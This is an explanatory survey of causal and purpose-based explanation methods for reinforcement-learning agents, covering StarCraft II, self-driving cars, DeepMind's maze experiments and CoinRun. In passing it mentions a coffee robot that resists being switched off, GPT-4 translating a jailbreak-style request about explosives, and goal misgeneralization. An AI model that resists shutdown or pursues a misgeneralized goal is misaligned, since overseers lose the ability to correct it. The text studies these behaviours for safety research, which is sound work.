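The researchers call this an approximation, and it is rough because a big change can be a bad one, such as a sudden loss of health. As printed, the procedure also compares raw numbers, so a variable that runs into the hundreds can outweigh the number of barracks just because of its scale.

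Linear regression predicted 94.7 per cent of the agent's actions in StarCraft II, slightly more than decision trees and neural networks. The equations did worst in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, where the best of the three methods reached only 56.9 per cent. In the other four tasks, the best accuracy ranged from 69.7 to 86.0 per cent. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the equations do best where the causal structure is clear. They also note that their model cannot accurately handle continuous actions like those in BipedalWalker, where the agent chooses amounts instead of picking from a list.

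The StarCraft II figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the agent took each action. If it attacked in nine steps out of ten, always guessing "attack" would be right 90 per cent of the time. The paper gives no such baseline. The follow-up paper's decision tree, which is not a causal model, predicted the agent's actions better than the equations did in all six tasks.

### Learning the arrows from data

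Madumal and colleagues list the need for a ready-made graph as a weakness of their method. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from the agent's experience. Learning a separate graph for each action would leave little data for each graph and would be impossible with continuous actions, so they learn one graph for all actions. They then work out which of its arrows matter for a given action.

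All arrows in this graph run from one step to the next. They start at the current variables, including the action, and end at the variables of the next step. To decide whether to draw an arrow from a current variable u to a next-step variable v, a statistical test checks whether u still helps to predict v when all the other current variables are known. The condition for an arrow is

P(v | u, rest) ≠ P(v | rest)

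where "rest" means all the other current variables. For example, the number of depots tends to grow as the game goes on, so the clock alone is a fair guide to how many depots there will be. But once we know how many depots there are now and what the agent is building, the clock adds nothing, and the test finds no arrow from time to depots.

Yu and colleagues prove that this rule finds the right arrows if the variables at the next step do not directly affect each other and no coincidence in the data hides a real effect. The proof also assumes that the variables fully describe the situation, which is doubtful in their StarCraft II task, where they reduced hundreds of variables to six.

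They then fit a small neural network to each next-step variable, with an *attention* mechanism that gives each of its causes a weight between 0 and 1. The weight of cause i is

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σ exp(kₘ · q))

The network computes the vector q from the action alone, and kᵢ is a vector learned for variable i. The sum runs over all the state variables with arrows to the variable in question, and the 1 is the action's own share. The weights therefore change with the action. The program builds an action influence model by keeping, for each action, only the arrows whose weights exceed a threshold. Because the network can compute q from any number, the method works for continuous actions, such as the engine throttles in the spacecraft-landing task LunarLander.

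To test the method, the researchers built an artificial environment in which they knew the true causal dependencies and several variables were spuriously correlated. The method got 99.3 per cent of the dependencies right, compared with 97.0 per cent for separate graphs and 90.0 per cent for attention alone. Attention alone also went wrong in StarCraft II, where it gave the game clock a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots. This would lead to the explanation that there are now 4 depots because the time is 140.

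In that StarCraft II task, the agent has 15 minutes to train as many marines (basic soldiers) as it can. The learned graph correctly shows that barracks depend on depots, since the game requires a player to have a depot before building a barracks. This dependency is a good reason to build a depot first, but the chain that Madumal and colleagues give for their depot example leaves it out.

In one example from this task, the complete explanation is that the agent builds depots because their number then rises from 7 to 11 while money falls from 505 to 330. Barracks increase from 1 to 3 after two steps and to 6 after three, and marines increase from 0 to 6 after four. The minimally complete explanation includes only the marines and the reward of 6 that they bring. It is much easier to read, but it omits the barracks, which connect the depots to the marines.

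The learned graph also has no arrow from workers to money, even though workers in StarCraft II collect the minerals that serve as money. Yu and colleagues suggest the arrow is missing because the agent too rarely tried to build more workers. A graph learned this way therefore depends on the agent's behavior as well as the rules of the game.

Gaps in a causal model are easy to misread. In LunarLander, the method found no causes for whether the spacecraft was at rest. The researchers say that the agent's behaviour gave too few opportunities to reveal them, but they also conclude that resting is not an important consideration for the agent. That conclusion doesn't follow, because if the data are too limited to show what causes the craft to rest, the missing arrows are little evidence of what matters to the agent.

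To answer "why not?", the program replaces the agent's action with the foil and simulates the next several steps, using the learned model for the game and the agent's own policy for its later actions. It then compares the resulting chain with the real one. This clearly improves on the depot example because it changes the action the spectator asked about. But it still lacks abduction, so the simulation doesn't reproduce the luck in the real run, and some of the difference between the two chains may be due to luck.

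This method relies on experience recorded while the agent behaves roughly as usual. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead intervene by randomly disturbing the agent's actions. They observe the effect on its total reward and learn a small causal model that responds to such changes in roughly the same way as the full system. They have tried it on tasks including robot table tennis. Random disturbances are better evidence of causation than records of ordinary play, but the resulting model explains why a policy succeeds or fails overall, which is a different question from the spectator's.

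### A graph without actions

*CausalXRL* also learns its graph from data, but does not label the arrows with actions. The researchers argue that such labels are of little use in games where each side controls many units at once. For example, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base would appear whenever those units were destroying the base, which anyone watching can already see. They want the graph to show strategy instead, through how the number of one kind of unit affects the numbers of others.

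Their main example is MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game for research in which a blue and a red side collect resources, produce units and fight. The raw state describes each of the 256 squares on the map by 27 features. The researchers replace it with counts, such as the number of blue barracks or red heavy units. The program then builds the graph as follows:

1. It replays recorded games and saves the counts each time any of them changes.
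2. It calculates how much each count changed from one record to the next, and rescales the counts so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
3. For each pair of features, it fits a model that predicts the change in one from the level of the other and the levels of the remaining features. The model is a set of Bayesian additive regression trees, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and estimates its own uncertainty.
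4. It uses the model to predict the change twice, with the possible cause set to 1 and then to 0. The difference between the predictions is the estimated effect.
5. It draws an arrow if the middle 95 per cent of the estimates are all above zero or all below it.

The result is a *global* graph, which summarises all the recorded games. For a single moment in a game, the program applies the same trained models to the current counts. This gives a *local* graph, with a number on each arrow showing the strength of the effect.

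In the paper's example of a local graph, a blue worker is building a barracks while red is already producing a heavy unit. More blue barracks lead to more blue ranged units, which can attack from a distance. More blue ranged or heavy units lead to fewer red heavy units. Blue's ranged and heavy units reduce each other's numbers, with an effect of −0.88 from ranged to heavy and −0.55 from heavy to ranged.

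The program doesn't write out an answer, so people have to work it out from the graph. If asked why blue is building a barracks, they could reply that it leads to ranged units, which reduce the threat from red's heavy units. The graph gives them less information for answering "why not heavy units?" The researchers interpret the two negative arrows as a trade-off in what the agent produces, and take the stronger effect of ranged units as support for the ranged strategy. But those numbers measure how blue's units affect each other, not which kind is better against red.

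The researchers checked the graph against the game. A blue ranged unit did later destroy a red heavy unit, and when the researchers simulated producing more blue heavy units, one of those also destroyed a red heavy unit. These checks support the graph only weakly, because both kinds of unit are built to destroy enemies and each check covered a single case.

In a sensitivity test in the appendix, requiring 99 per cent of the estimates to agree instead of 95 removed the arrows between blue's heavy and ranged units from the global graph, so the trade-off between them is among the graph's less certain findings. Raising the threshold from 90 to 95 per cent had already removed the arrows from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy units. The rules guarantee both effects, because bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units. The method is meant to avoid false arrows,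 and it evidently misses some true ones as a result.

It may not avoid all the false ones either. The estimates are causal only if the recorded features include every confounder, and the researchers assume they do. That assumption is hard to accept for MicroRTS, because the counts leave out the units' positions and damage. The researchers do include the time elapsed, to avoid mistakes like the one about depots and the clock.

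To test whether local graphs match what agents do, the researchers treated the agent's action as another feature and predicted it from the features with arrows leading to it, giving more weight to stronger arrows. They compared the results with a linear model and a single decision tree, which used the state features without a graph. The table gives the percentage of actions predicted correctly.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
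|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

The causal method did worse than the plain decision tree in CartPole, the simplest task, and better by nearly six points in MicroRTS-Lite. The comparison doesn't show how much the causal graph contributed, because the causal method also combines many trees, which usually predict better than one, and the researchers did not test the same combination without the graph. They also excluded cases in which the graph gave no cause for the action. The advantage in speed is clearer. Building the graph for MicroRTS-Lite took half a second, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two standard methods that use independence tests.

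Experts still have to choose the features, even though they no longer have to draw the arrows. Yu and colleagues' method has the same limitation, since somebody must first divide the environment into variables. The appendix to *CausalXRL* describes how a group of experts can choose the features. Each expert watches recorded games and proposes features independently. The group then debates conflicting proposals while looking at the same moments of play, and takes a vote in which more confident votes count for more. Finally, the researchers write code to extract the chosen features and check its output against the experts' labels on new games.

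This is a sensible way to find features that people understand, and it could include ideas such as "attack pressure" that a simple count would miss, but it also limits what the method can discover. If an agent wins by luring enemy units away from their base and no expert proposes that as a feature, explanations based on the graph will attribute the win to something else or leave it unexplained.

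## The view that people explain agents by their purposes

When asked why she had built a supply depot, a StarCraft player would probably answer that she wanted a bigger army. People explain each other's actions by goals and beliefs all the time. On a rival view, they explain artificial agents in the same way, so researchers should offer them explanations that cite goals and beliefs. The literature calls these explanations *teleological*; a plainer name is *purpose explanations*. A *mechanistic explanation* instead cites the prior events or conditions that produced the behaviour, such as the agent having only one depot.

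### Why people cite goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this habit the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes this stance treats a thing as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act sensibly on them. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of people who went to the fridge because they wanted a beer and believed there was one inside. The stance appears very early in childhood. People can take it without thinking that a machine has a mind, since those who complain that their car "doesn't want to start today" may just find this a convenient way to talk.

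People also take this stance towards robots. Malle developed a scheme for sorting everyday explanations of behaviour, which he and de Graaf applied to robots. Kopecka and Such (2025) report in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* that people explain the intentional actions of robots, like those of humans, by beliefs, desires and the background to these. Some of these explanations state a desire outright ("the robot wants to look after the user's health"), while others give only the aim ("to keep the plant healthy").

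Gyevnar and colleagues also give an argument, taken from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and others, that goals are good causes to cite because they can lead to the same outcome under many different circumstances. If I intend to drive home and my usual road is closed, I take another road and still get home, whereas the usual road matters only when it is open. Similarly, a spectator who hears "it wants a bigger army" could predict what the agent will do in many situations, including what it will do if the enemy destroys the new depot, while "it had only one depot" applies to one moment.

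This advantage depends on whether the agent adapts as a person would. A driver who wants to get home finds a new route, but a program that has only learned to turn left at the church may not.

### The driving study

The most direct evidence about which explanations people prefer comes from the study of self-driving cars by Gyevnar and colleagues. They made 14 short animated scenes, viewed from above, in which a blue car does something that might need explaining, such as braking sharply when a ball rolls into the road. Fifty-four people in the United States each watched seven scenes. They knew the blue car's destination, and they responded to four prompts about each scene:

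- The descriptive prompt was "Describe the actions of the blue car."
- The purpose prompt asked why the car "took these actions over different actions to reach its goal".
- The mechanistic prompt asked how the car "was influenced in the scenario to take these actions".
- The counterfactual prompt was "Describe changes to the scenario so that the blue vehicle takes different actions."

The prompts differ in more than the kind of explanation requested. The counterfactual prompt calls for a change to the scene, not an explanation, and the purpose prompt calls for a comparison with other actions as well as a goal.

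The researchers set the descriptions aside and showed the other 986 responses to 382 new people. Each watched one scene and judged 13 explanations of it. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. The raters also judged how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, with other road users, and with the road layout or traffic laws.

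In one scene, the blue car turns right and stops at a crossing for two pedestrians. A response to the purpose prompt, that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, scored 4.8. A response to the mechanistic prompt, that the waiting pedestrians made the car stop and the sharp turn made it slow down, scored 4.78. A counterfactual response, that without pedestrians the car could have sped up at once, scored 4.33.

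The gaps were smaller across the whole study. Compared with the counterfactual prompt, the mechanistic prompt raised quality by 0.10 on the fitted model's scale, and the purpose prompt raised it by 0.09. Both 95 per cent intervals lay above zero, so the advantage is probably real, but it is small. The mechanistic prompt did as well as the purpose prompt, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer purposes to ordinary prior causes.

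The evidence for purposes comes instead from how the raters judged the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to them to deal with the car's goals, the better they rated it, and this was a stronger predictor of their quality ratings than anything else the researchers measured. This relationship held even for responses to the mechanistic and counterfactual prompts. However, the same people gave both ratings, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it generously on everything, including how much it tells them about the car's goals.

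Raters judged that 73 per cent of the responses combined at least two kinds of explanation, which may be why the purpose and mechanistic prompts did equally well. Even among the plain descriptions, 38 per cent contained phrases that the researchers took as signs of purpose. Some of these phrases, such as "in order to", are good evidence of purpose, but others are weak, since "The car had to stop" need not express one.

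The poor result for counterfactuals applies to only one type. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that "if the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the cause of the action. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" changes the action itself, and so gives the car's reason for stopping. The study's prompt was for the first type. An answer to "why not a barracks?" that compares the results of two actions is of the second type, so the poor result doesn't apply to it.

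The researchers also tested whether people explain machines differently from human drivers. They told half of the 54 writers that the blue car was self-driving and just called it a "car" for the rest. The two groups' explanations scored about the same for quality and for purpose, and the data favoured a model with no difference by about 50 to 1. This is good evidence that the label didn't change what people wrote, but weaker evidence about which explanations people accept, because the raters' questions always called the car self-driving.

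The researchers designed the scenes and drew them with animation software, so there was no trained agent that an explanation could describe correctly or incorrectly. Driving is also familiar, and most participants had a licence. The study shows how people explain sensible behaviour that they understand well, but people watching a reinforcement-learning agent are not usually in that situation.

### What people infer about trained agents and robots

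Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, did use real reinforcement-learning agents. They showed nine people videos of a Q-learning agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and asked them to think aloud. The researchers counted 50 remarks about how the agent made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned. People therefore mentioned goals regularly, but less often than the agent's decisions or knowledge. In one of their two questions, the researchers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged people to describe it as a thinking creature.

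Some observers inferred that the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible". The reward didn't include safety, but avoiding holes was a means to the reward, since an agent that falls in never reaches the exit. An observer who mistakes a means for a goal might expect the agent to be careful even where carelessness wouldn't reduce its reward.

A second study, with 34 people, used a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed medicine across a table. Participants again named goals, including efficiency and accuracy, but the questionnaire had asked them directly what goals the robot had. Even so, some said it had none, mostly while watching the early stages of training. People seem not to adopt the intentional stance when behaviour looks aimless.

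Kopecka and Such studied how people expect robots to explain their actions. They showed each of 180 people in the United Kingdom a picture of one of three household robots: a machine on wheels with a single arm, a small humanoid, or a lifelike replica of a woman. Each person read descriptions of ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each, which produced 1,800 explanations. The share of explanations implying that the robot could perceive, think or want things ranged from 64 per cent for the machine on wheels to 74 per cent for the replica.

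These percentages depend on a broad definition of explanations that imply a mind. "The fridge was empty" counted, because the robot must have perceived the fridge, while an explanation that mentioned the robot's sensors did not. The empty fridge is an ordinary mechanistic cause under the driving study's definitions. The percentages therefore show that people rarely expect robots to talk about their programming, but they overstate how often people expect a purpose.

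Only two of the 1,800 explanations named an alternative action. In one, the robot had hung up the washing instead of using the tumble dryer, to save money. This can be reconciled with Miller's view that nearly all why-questions have a foil, because he allows the foil to be unspoken, and the question here was just why the robot did it. The finding suggests that explanations needn't spell out a contrast unless someone has asked about one, as the spectator does by asking why the agent didn't build a barracks.

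### From 240 explanations to the distal model

The 240 explanations of StarCraft II agents collected for *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* are relevant to both views. The 30 participants were in three groups of ten. The first group only watched the agent play, the second also read explanations that linked its actions to the state of the game, and the third read causal explanations. Each person then wrote eight explanations of new behaviour, and the researchers labelled the ideas in them.

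People most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, such as the number of barracks. References to time came third, and the researchers interpret these as references to future actions. Their summary says the explanations were *predominantly* about future actions, but this ranking doesn't support so strong a claim. The category also covered any reference to time, including the remark that the agent would want to train marines "right away". People often mentioned objectives and goals as well. People in all three groups mentioned causes, including the group that had read no explanations.

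It is often unclear whether these explanations are about causes or purposes. One participant wrote that you need an army to attack and can get one by training marines. The researchers labelled this as causal, but it is just as much a statement about means and ends. Another wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks". This could support either view, because it describes a chain of causes and presents the last step as the agent's goal.

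The researchers read it as an opportunity chain, in which barracks enable the training of soldiers and the soldiers make attacks possible. In Hilton's example of the fall on the ice, the *distal*, or remote, event is the storm, which lies in the past. The researchers turn this around and define an agent's *distal action* as the later action that depends most on its present one. They then built an explanation model that adds the distal action to its answers. It works as follows:

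1. A decision tree learns to imitate the agent from records of its states and actions. This is a *surrogate policy*, a simple, readable model trained to imitate the agent's choices. The tree can have only as many end points as there are actions, four in StarCraft II, which keeps the reasons short.
2. To explain an action, the program follows the tree down to that action and lists the variables it tests on the way. In one example the agent builds a supply depot, and the tree has tested the number of soldiers (4) and barracks (1).
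3. The program keeps only the variables that also lie on the causal chain from the action to the rewards. Barracks don't lie on the chain from depots, so the explanation mentions the 4 soldiers and the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.
4. A recurrent neural network, a type that processes sequences, reads the recent states and actions and predicts the distal action. The program adds this action to the explanation if it belongs to the same causal chain.

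The third step can delete a real reason. The tree chose the depot partly because of the number of barracks, which can affect the choice even if depots have no effect on that number.

For "why not?" questions, the program changes the values that the tree tests until the tree picks the foil. In one example, the agent has 3 barracks and builds a depot, and the tree splits at 2 barracks. The program lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, and the tree then picks building a barracks. A count of 1.99 is impossible in practice, but the answer still makes sense if it is read to mean that the tree, which imitates the agent, would have picked another barracks with two or fewer.

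In the researchers' main example, an agent trains marines when the spectator expected it to build a barracks. The older causal explanation is that training marines gives the agent more units, which helps it destroy the enemy. The distal explanation adds that the number of units is "less than the optimal number 18" and that the agent trains marines "to enable the action attack". The phrase about enabling an attack is much closer to what a player would say. The optimal number is confusing, because the accompanying text gives the actual number of units as 10 and the counterfactual number as 5, and doesn't explain where 18 comes from.

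The method also doesn't establish that one action "enables" the next. In StarCraft II, a player can't train marines without a barracks, so building one does enable training. But an agent with 10 soldiers can already attack without training more. The network learns which action tends to come next in the chain, and an attack may follow training only because the agent usually does things in that order. Even when one action does enable another, the agent may not have taken the first for the sake of the second. The explanations helped people in a test with 90 participants, which is evidence that they are useful but not that they identify the agent's purpose.

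### Purposes as causes

Defenders of causal explanation can reply that purposes are causes. Gyevnar and colleagues accept this. In their example, a car stops for pedestrians because it has calculated that not stopping would have worse consequences. This calculation happened before the car stopped and made it stop, whereas the accident it avoided never happened and so cannot have caused anything. On this account, explaining an action by its purpose means citing a particular kind of cause. The action influence model already does this in part, because its answers end with a goal.

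The reply works well for a program that makes such a calculation, but it is harder to apply to a model-free agent. Such an agent may build a depot only because the depot has the higher score. That score adds up everything that might follow, so nobody can infer a purpose from it.

The reward reflects what its designers wanted the agent to achieve, but it is not a safe guide to the agent's own goal, because an agent can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. The goals in the action influence model come from the researchers' graph, so they would be the same for a good agent, a bad agent and one that had learned the wrong goal.

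### Finding purposes by simulating alternatives

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one attempt to find purposes by calculation, a program called CEMA. It explains the decisions of a self-driving car among other vehicles and needs no causal graph. In the main example, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. To explain why, CEMA starts from a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways the traffic could have developed. The car changes lanes in only some of them.

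To find the purpose, CEMA compares the rewards in the two groups. The car's reward has several components, including journey time, collisions and how sharply the car accelerates. For each component *i*, CEMA calculates

wᵢ = E[rᵢ | lane change] − E[rᵢ | no lane change]

where E is the average over the simulations. Suppose the car changes lanes in 60 simulations and arrives after 20 seconds on average, but takes 26 seconds in the other 40. If the other components hardly differ, the largest difference is in journey time, and CEMA answers that changing lanes will "decrease the time to goal".

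The passenger can then ask why changing lanes is faster. To give this mechanistic answer, CEMA uses a method based on Quillien and Lucas's theory of how people select causes. It identifies features of the other vehicles' behaviour that tend to accompany the lane change across the simulations. Here, the answer is that the other vehicle is slower and about to turn right. The short conversation thus gives the passenger both a purpose and a prior cause, much as people combined the two in the driving study.

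CEMA's comparison would improve on the depot explanation, in which both actions led to the same goal. If the agent destroyed an average of 12 enemy units after building a depot and 9 after building a barracks, the difference of 3 would be a reason to prefer the depot.

The formula comes from randomised trials, but CEMA doesn't assign the lane change at random. If the simulated car changes lanes mainly when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the braking will also slow its journeys in those simulations, and the comparison will understate the time the lane change saved. This is the same problem as with the rain and the umbrella. For purposes, CEMA goes back to just before the action, which makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

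In four traffic scenes, CEMA's answers agreed with explanations by the experts who had developed the car's planning program. When the researchers put 20 vehicles into one scene, CEMA still identified the same main causes. In a study with 200 people, its explanations scored about as well as the best-rated ones written by people. Participants who had read explanations also trusted self-driving cars slightly more than those who had not, but the explanations were a mix of CEMA's and human ones.

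The car in these tests suited CEMA because its planner simulates possible journeys and compares their rewards, so its designers had already listed its goals. CEMA needs such a list and a program that can simulate what happens next. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that a trained policy could supply the simulations, but they did not test CEMA on one. CEMA would also have nothing to compare if an agent always built a depot in a given position, unless somebody forced it to do something else. If a trained agent had learned to pursue something missing from the list of rewards, CEMA could not include it in an explanation.

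### A formal test of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that leads to a test for agents whose goals nobody knows. The basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have reason to prefer its action once the outcome was guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow without water.

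The test separates purposes from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it.

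In the formal version, an agent follows a policy π when it could have followed another policy π′. The outcome *o* is its reason for preferring π if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, *o* guaranteed]

U is the utility that the agent maximises. On the right side, *o* is as it would have been under π, even though the agent follows π′. The alternative π′ serves as a foil, so the definition applies to a contrastive question.

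In the earlier example, the depot scored 8.1 and the barracks 7.4. Suppose the army will grow as much as it would with a depot, whichever building the agent chooses. If this raises the barracks' score to 8.3, the larger army was the reason for preferring the depot. If it raises the score only to 7.6, the larger army was not a sufficient reason by itself.

An agent can also have several reasons that are sufficient only together. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and no one reason would have been enough. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the condition. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, is not in the set because guaranteeing it makes no difference.

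The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and operate the espresso machine, because it could skip either step if somebody else had already done it. The definition gives a way to state that the robot bought coffee *in order to* deliver it, which the equation for the coffee robot lacked. By the same reasoning, a robot that resists being switched off before it has fetched the coffee does so intentionally.

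Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore can't intend something that it believes it cannot affect. The two views share some common ground, since a causal chain and an intention both require a path from the action through the outcome to something the agent values. But a path is not enough for intention, because the graph of the StarCraft II game contains one from depots through soldiers to destroyed units whatever the agent's reasons were.

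The first definition assumes that we know the agent's beliefs and utility, which we usually don't for a trained network. The researchers therefore give a second definition that relies only on behaviour. Under this definition, an outcome was part of the agent's reason for acting if the agent changes its policy when we alter the environment to guarantee that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent finds the best policy after every possible change to its environment and changes its original policy only when it gains by doing so.

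They apply the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent kept going to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin in front of it, so by this test getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Strictly, the definition also requires checking every smallest set of outcomes that includes the coin, which the researchers admit is infeasible.

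The behavioural test can also give false positives. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may apply to any system that adapts to changes. That would seem to include a thermostat, which switches the heater off if the room is going to be warm without it. They think the definition is more suitable for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

Guaranteeing an outcome may also change something else. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when the researchers asked it to, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. GPT-4 more likely refused because the added sentence named the explosive in plain English, which either revealed what the text was about or made avoiding harm weigh more heavily than being helpful.

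Trained game-playing agents raise the opposite problem. Their policies are usually fixed once training ends, and few would find the best response to every change in the game. If we changed the rules so that the army grew without depots, an agent that had learned to build depots at certain moments might go on building them, because nothing it could observe at those moments had changed. The behavioural test would then imply that a larger army was not the agent's purpose, even if building depots scored well in training because it made larger armies possible. This conclusion may well be right, since a spectator who believed that the agent wanted a larger army would wrongly expect it to stop building depots.

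## The view that only experiments on the agent reveal causes

Most of the explanations described so far start from a record of what an agent did and work back to its causes or purposes. On a third view, no such record is enough to identify the causes. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) argue that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so finding out which one an agent uses requires changing something and seeing how the agent responds. The researchers, who worked at Google's DeepMind, admit that they had often misread agents themselves because they lacked a rigorous method.

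Researchers who hold this view treat the agent's network as a black box. They put a trained agent into a simulated world, change one feature of the scene and record what the agent does. Their explanations use everyday concepts, such as the location of a reward, rather than individual neurons.

### The grass-and-sand maze

The first of their six cases is a maze shaped like a T. The agent walks up the stem and turns left or right. A reward pill lies at one end of the crossbar, and the round finishes when the agent reaches either end. The floor is either grass or sand. In the ordinary mazes the floor gives away the answer, because grass always goes with a pill on the left and sand with a pill on the right. (The text of the paper has the pairing the other way round. That is probably a slip, since in the table of results the agent that learned in these mazes goes left on grass and right on sand.)

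Agent A learned only in the ordinary mazes, while Agent B learned in all four combinations of floor and pill. In the ordinary mazes both agents find the pill more than 98 per cent of the time. An agent that ignored the pill and turned left on grass would do just as well there, but anyone watching A and B would think that both were looking for the pill.

To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers picked an ordinary maze at random and decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end, without changing the floor. They also changed the floor at random. The table gives the probabilities they estimated from 1,000 runs.

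| What the agent does | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left (ordinary mazes) | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill is on the right (ordinary mazes) | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the researchers set the pill's side to left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the researchers set the pill's side to right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the researchers set the floor to grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
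| Goes right when the researchers set the floor to sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Once the pill moves independently of the floor, agent A finds it about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Agent B finds it as often as before, and may never have missed. The estimation method pulls every figure slightly towards a half, so 250 successes in 250 runs would give an estimate of 251/252, or 0.996.

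The first and third rows both concern a pill on the left, and for agent A they differ enormously. To see why, write T for the end the agent reaches, R for the side with the pill and F for the floor. The first row is an ordinary conditional probability, which we can split by floor:

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F, R = left) × P(F | R = left)

The sum runs over the two floors. For each floor, we take the chance that the agent goes left when the pill is on the left, and multiply it by how common that floor is *when the pill is on the left*. In the ordinary mazes a pill on the left always means grass, so grass has a weight of 1 and sand has a weight of 0. On grass, agent A goes left with probability 0.996. On sand it goes right with probability 0.987, which leaves 0.013 for going left. (The paper doesn't print the figure for sand with the pill on the left, so this assumes that the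 pill makes no difference to agent A.) The result is

0.996 × 1 + 0.013 × 0 = 0.996

The third row is the result of an intervention, do(R = left). For this we need the *adjustment formula*, which changes only the weights:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F, R = left) × P(F)

When the researchers choose the pill's side themselves, that side no longer reveals anything about the floor. Each floor therefore counts according to how common it is overall, which is half the time:

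0.996 × 0.5 + 0.013 × 0.5 ≈ 0.50

Agent B goes left with probability 0.996 on either floor, so changing the weights makes no difference, and the formula gives 0.996 again.

Agent A's reported figure is 0.536, slightly more than 0.50. A chance surplus of runs with grass would account for most of the gap. If 53 per cent of the runs had grass, the formula would give 0.53 for the left and 0.47 for the right, close to the 0.536 and 0.473 in the table. The researchers acknowledge the lack of margins of error as a weakness.

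Agent A goes left with probability 0.536 when the pill is on the left and 1 − 0.473 = 0.527 when the pill is on the right. Moving the pill therefore changes the probability by 0.009, whereas changing the floor changes it by 0.983. For agent B, moving the pill changes this probability by 0.992 and changing the floor changes it by 0.012.

The adjustment formula needs the probability that the agent goes left on sand when the pill is on the left. The ordinary mazes never combine sand with a pill on the left, so someone who watched a million rounds and recorded the floor each time would still not know that probability.

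But observation fails here only because the floor and the pill did not vary independently in the ordinary mazes. If they had, an observer could have found the answer in the records. Déletang and colleagues concede in a footnote that observation sometimes reveals part of a causal structure. So "only experiments reveal causes" is a little too strong. Telling possible causes apart requires cases where they vary independently, and an experiment is the dependable way to produce those cases.

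### A push in the corridor

Two of the other cases show that the hidden cause can be something other than the scenery. In one, a tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicates which way to turn at the far end. The agent can see only one tile in each direction, so it can't see the cue when it has to turn. Two agents nearly always turn the correct way. One of them has no memory, although their success seems to show that both remember the cue. It moves to the correct side of the corridor as soon as it sees the cue, and at the end it turns towards the nearer wall.

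The researchers pushed each agent to the opposite side partway along. The agent with a memory still reached the correct end 99.6 per cent of the time. The other agent reached it 10.7 per cent of the time after a grass cue and 0.4 per cent after a sand cue.

In the other case, a red and a blue agent step left or right at the same moment. One chooses at random and the other copies it, with occasional mistakes. Since the steps usually match whoever is leading, watching leaves the probability that blue leads at exactly 0.5. The researchers then forced red to step left. If blue is the copier, it should step right only by mistake, about one time in ten. If blue is the leader, it should step right half the time. So if blue does step right, the probability that blue leads is about

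0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83

The reported probability is 0.823. If blue steps left instead, the probability falls only to 0.361, which leaves the question fairly open. When a single experiment gives weak evidence, as it can, the remedy is to repeat it.

### The coin and the paddle

Agents have made the same mistake outside DeepMind's mazes, in well-known games, including one that nobody had set up to mislead them.

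The CoinRun agent that Ward and colleagues used to test for intentions comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Everything else varied, and the agent became good at dodging enemies and obstacles on its way there. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

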